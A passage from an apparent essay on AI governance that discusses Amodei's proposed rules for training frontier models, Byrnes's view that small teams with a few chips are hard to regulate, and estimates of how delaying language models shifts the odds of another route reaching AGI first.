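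If a large company found the algorithm, the rest of Amodei's plan would be more useful. The company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model, and again before using the model internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, and the government or licensed testers could block training. Unlike rules about releases, these rules would cover an unreleased system. They would still depend on somebody recognising early enough that an odd experimental system counted as a frontier model.

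### Rules for a few chips

Small groups are hard to control, first because they are hard to find. Ten H100s make up about one four-millionth of the chips now running. Byrnes thinks that knowing where every large data centre was and what it was running would help governments only slightly, because tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of AI once the method was known. He thinks regulating people who play with toy models and publish their results is hopeless. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

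Pressure on language models could help the people trying to replace them. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who does the most dangerous research into replacements describes it in safety-sounding terms, such as "robustness" or "controllability". These researchers can also tell campaigners against language models that they share their dislike of the technology.

Slowing down language models also gives other methods more time to produce the first AGI. In the simple formula for A, the middle estimate of 30% came from a median wait of 6 years for the self-improvement route and 14 for the new algorithm. If rules delayed only the self-improvement route by two years, A would rise to 36%. A delay of four months, Gould and Bostock's figure, would raise it to about 31%. A delay might still be worthwhile despite this increase, because people and language models could use the time to work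 on theory.

Byrnes names a few measures that might help a little. Governments could announce that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and they might make developers liable for harm. Liability could apply to a group of any size, but it would do little to deter people who expected to have a superintelligence before anyone could sue them. Funders may have more influence, though not over a team that pays for its own ten chips. A foundation or investor that pays for research on new learning methods could require the team to report surprising results to outside safety researchers, and to stop at an agreed level of ability until those researchers have examined the system.
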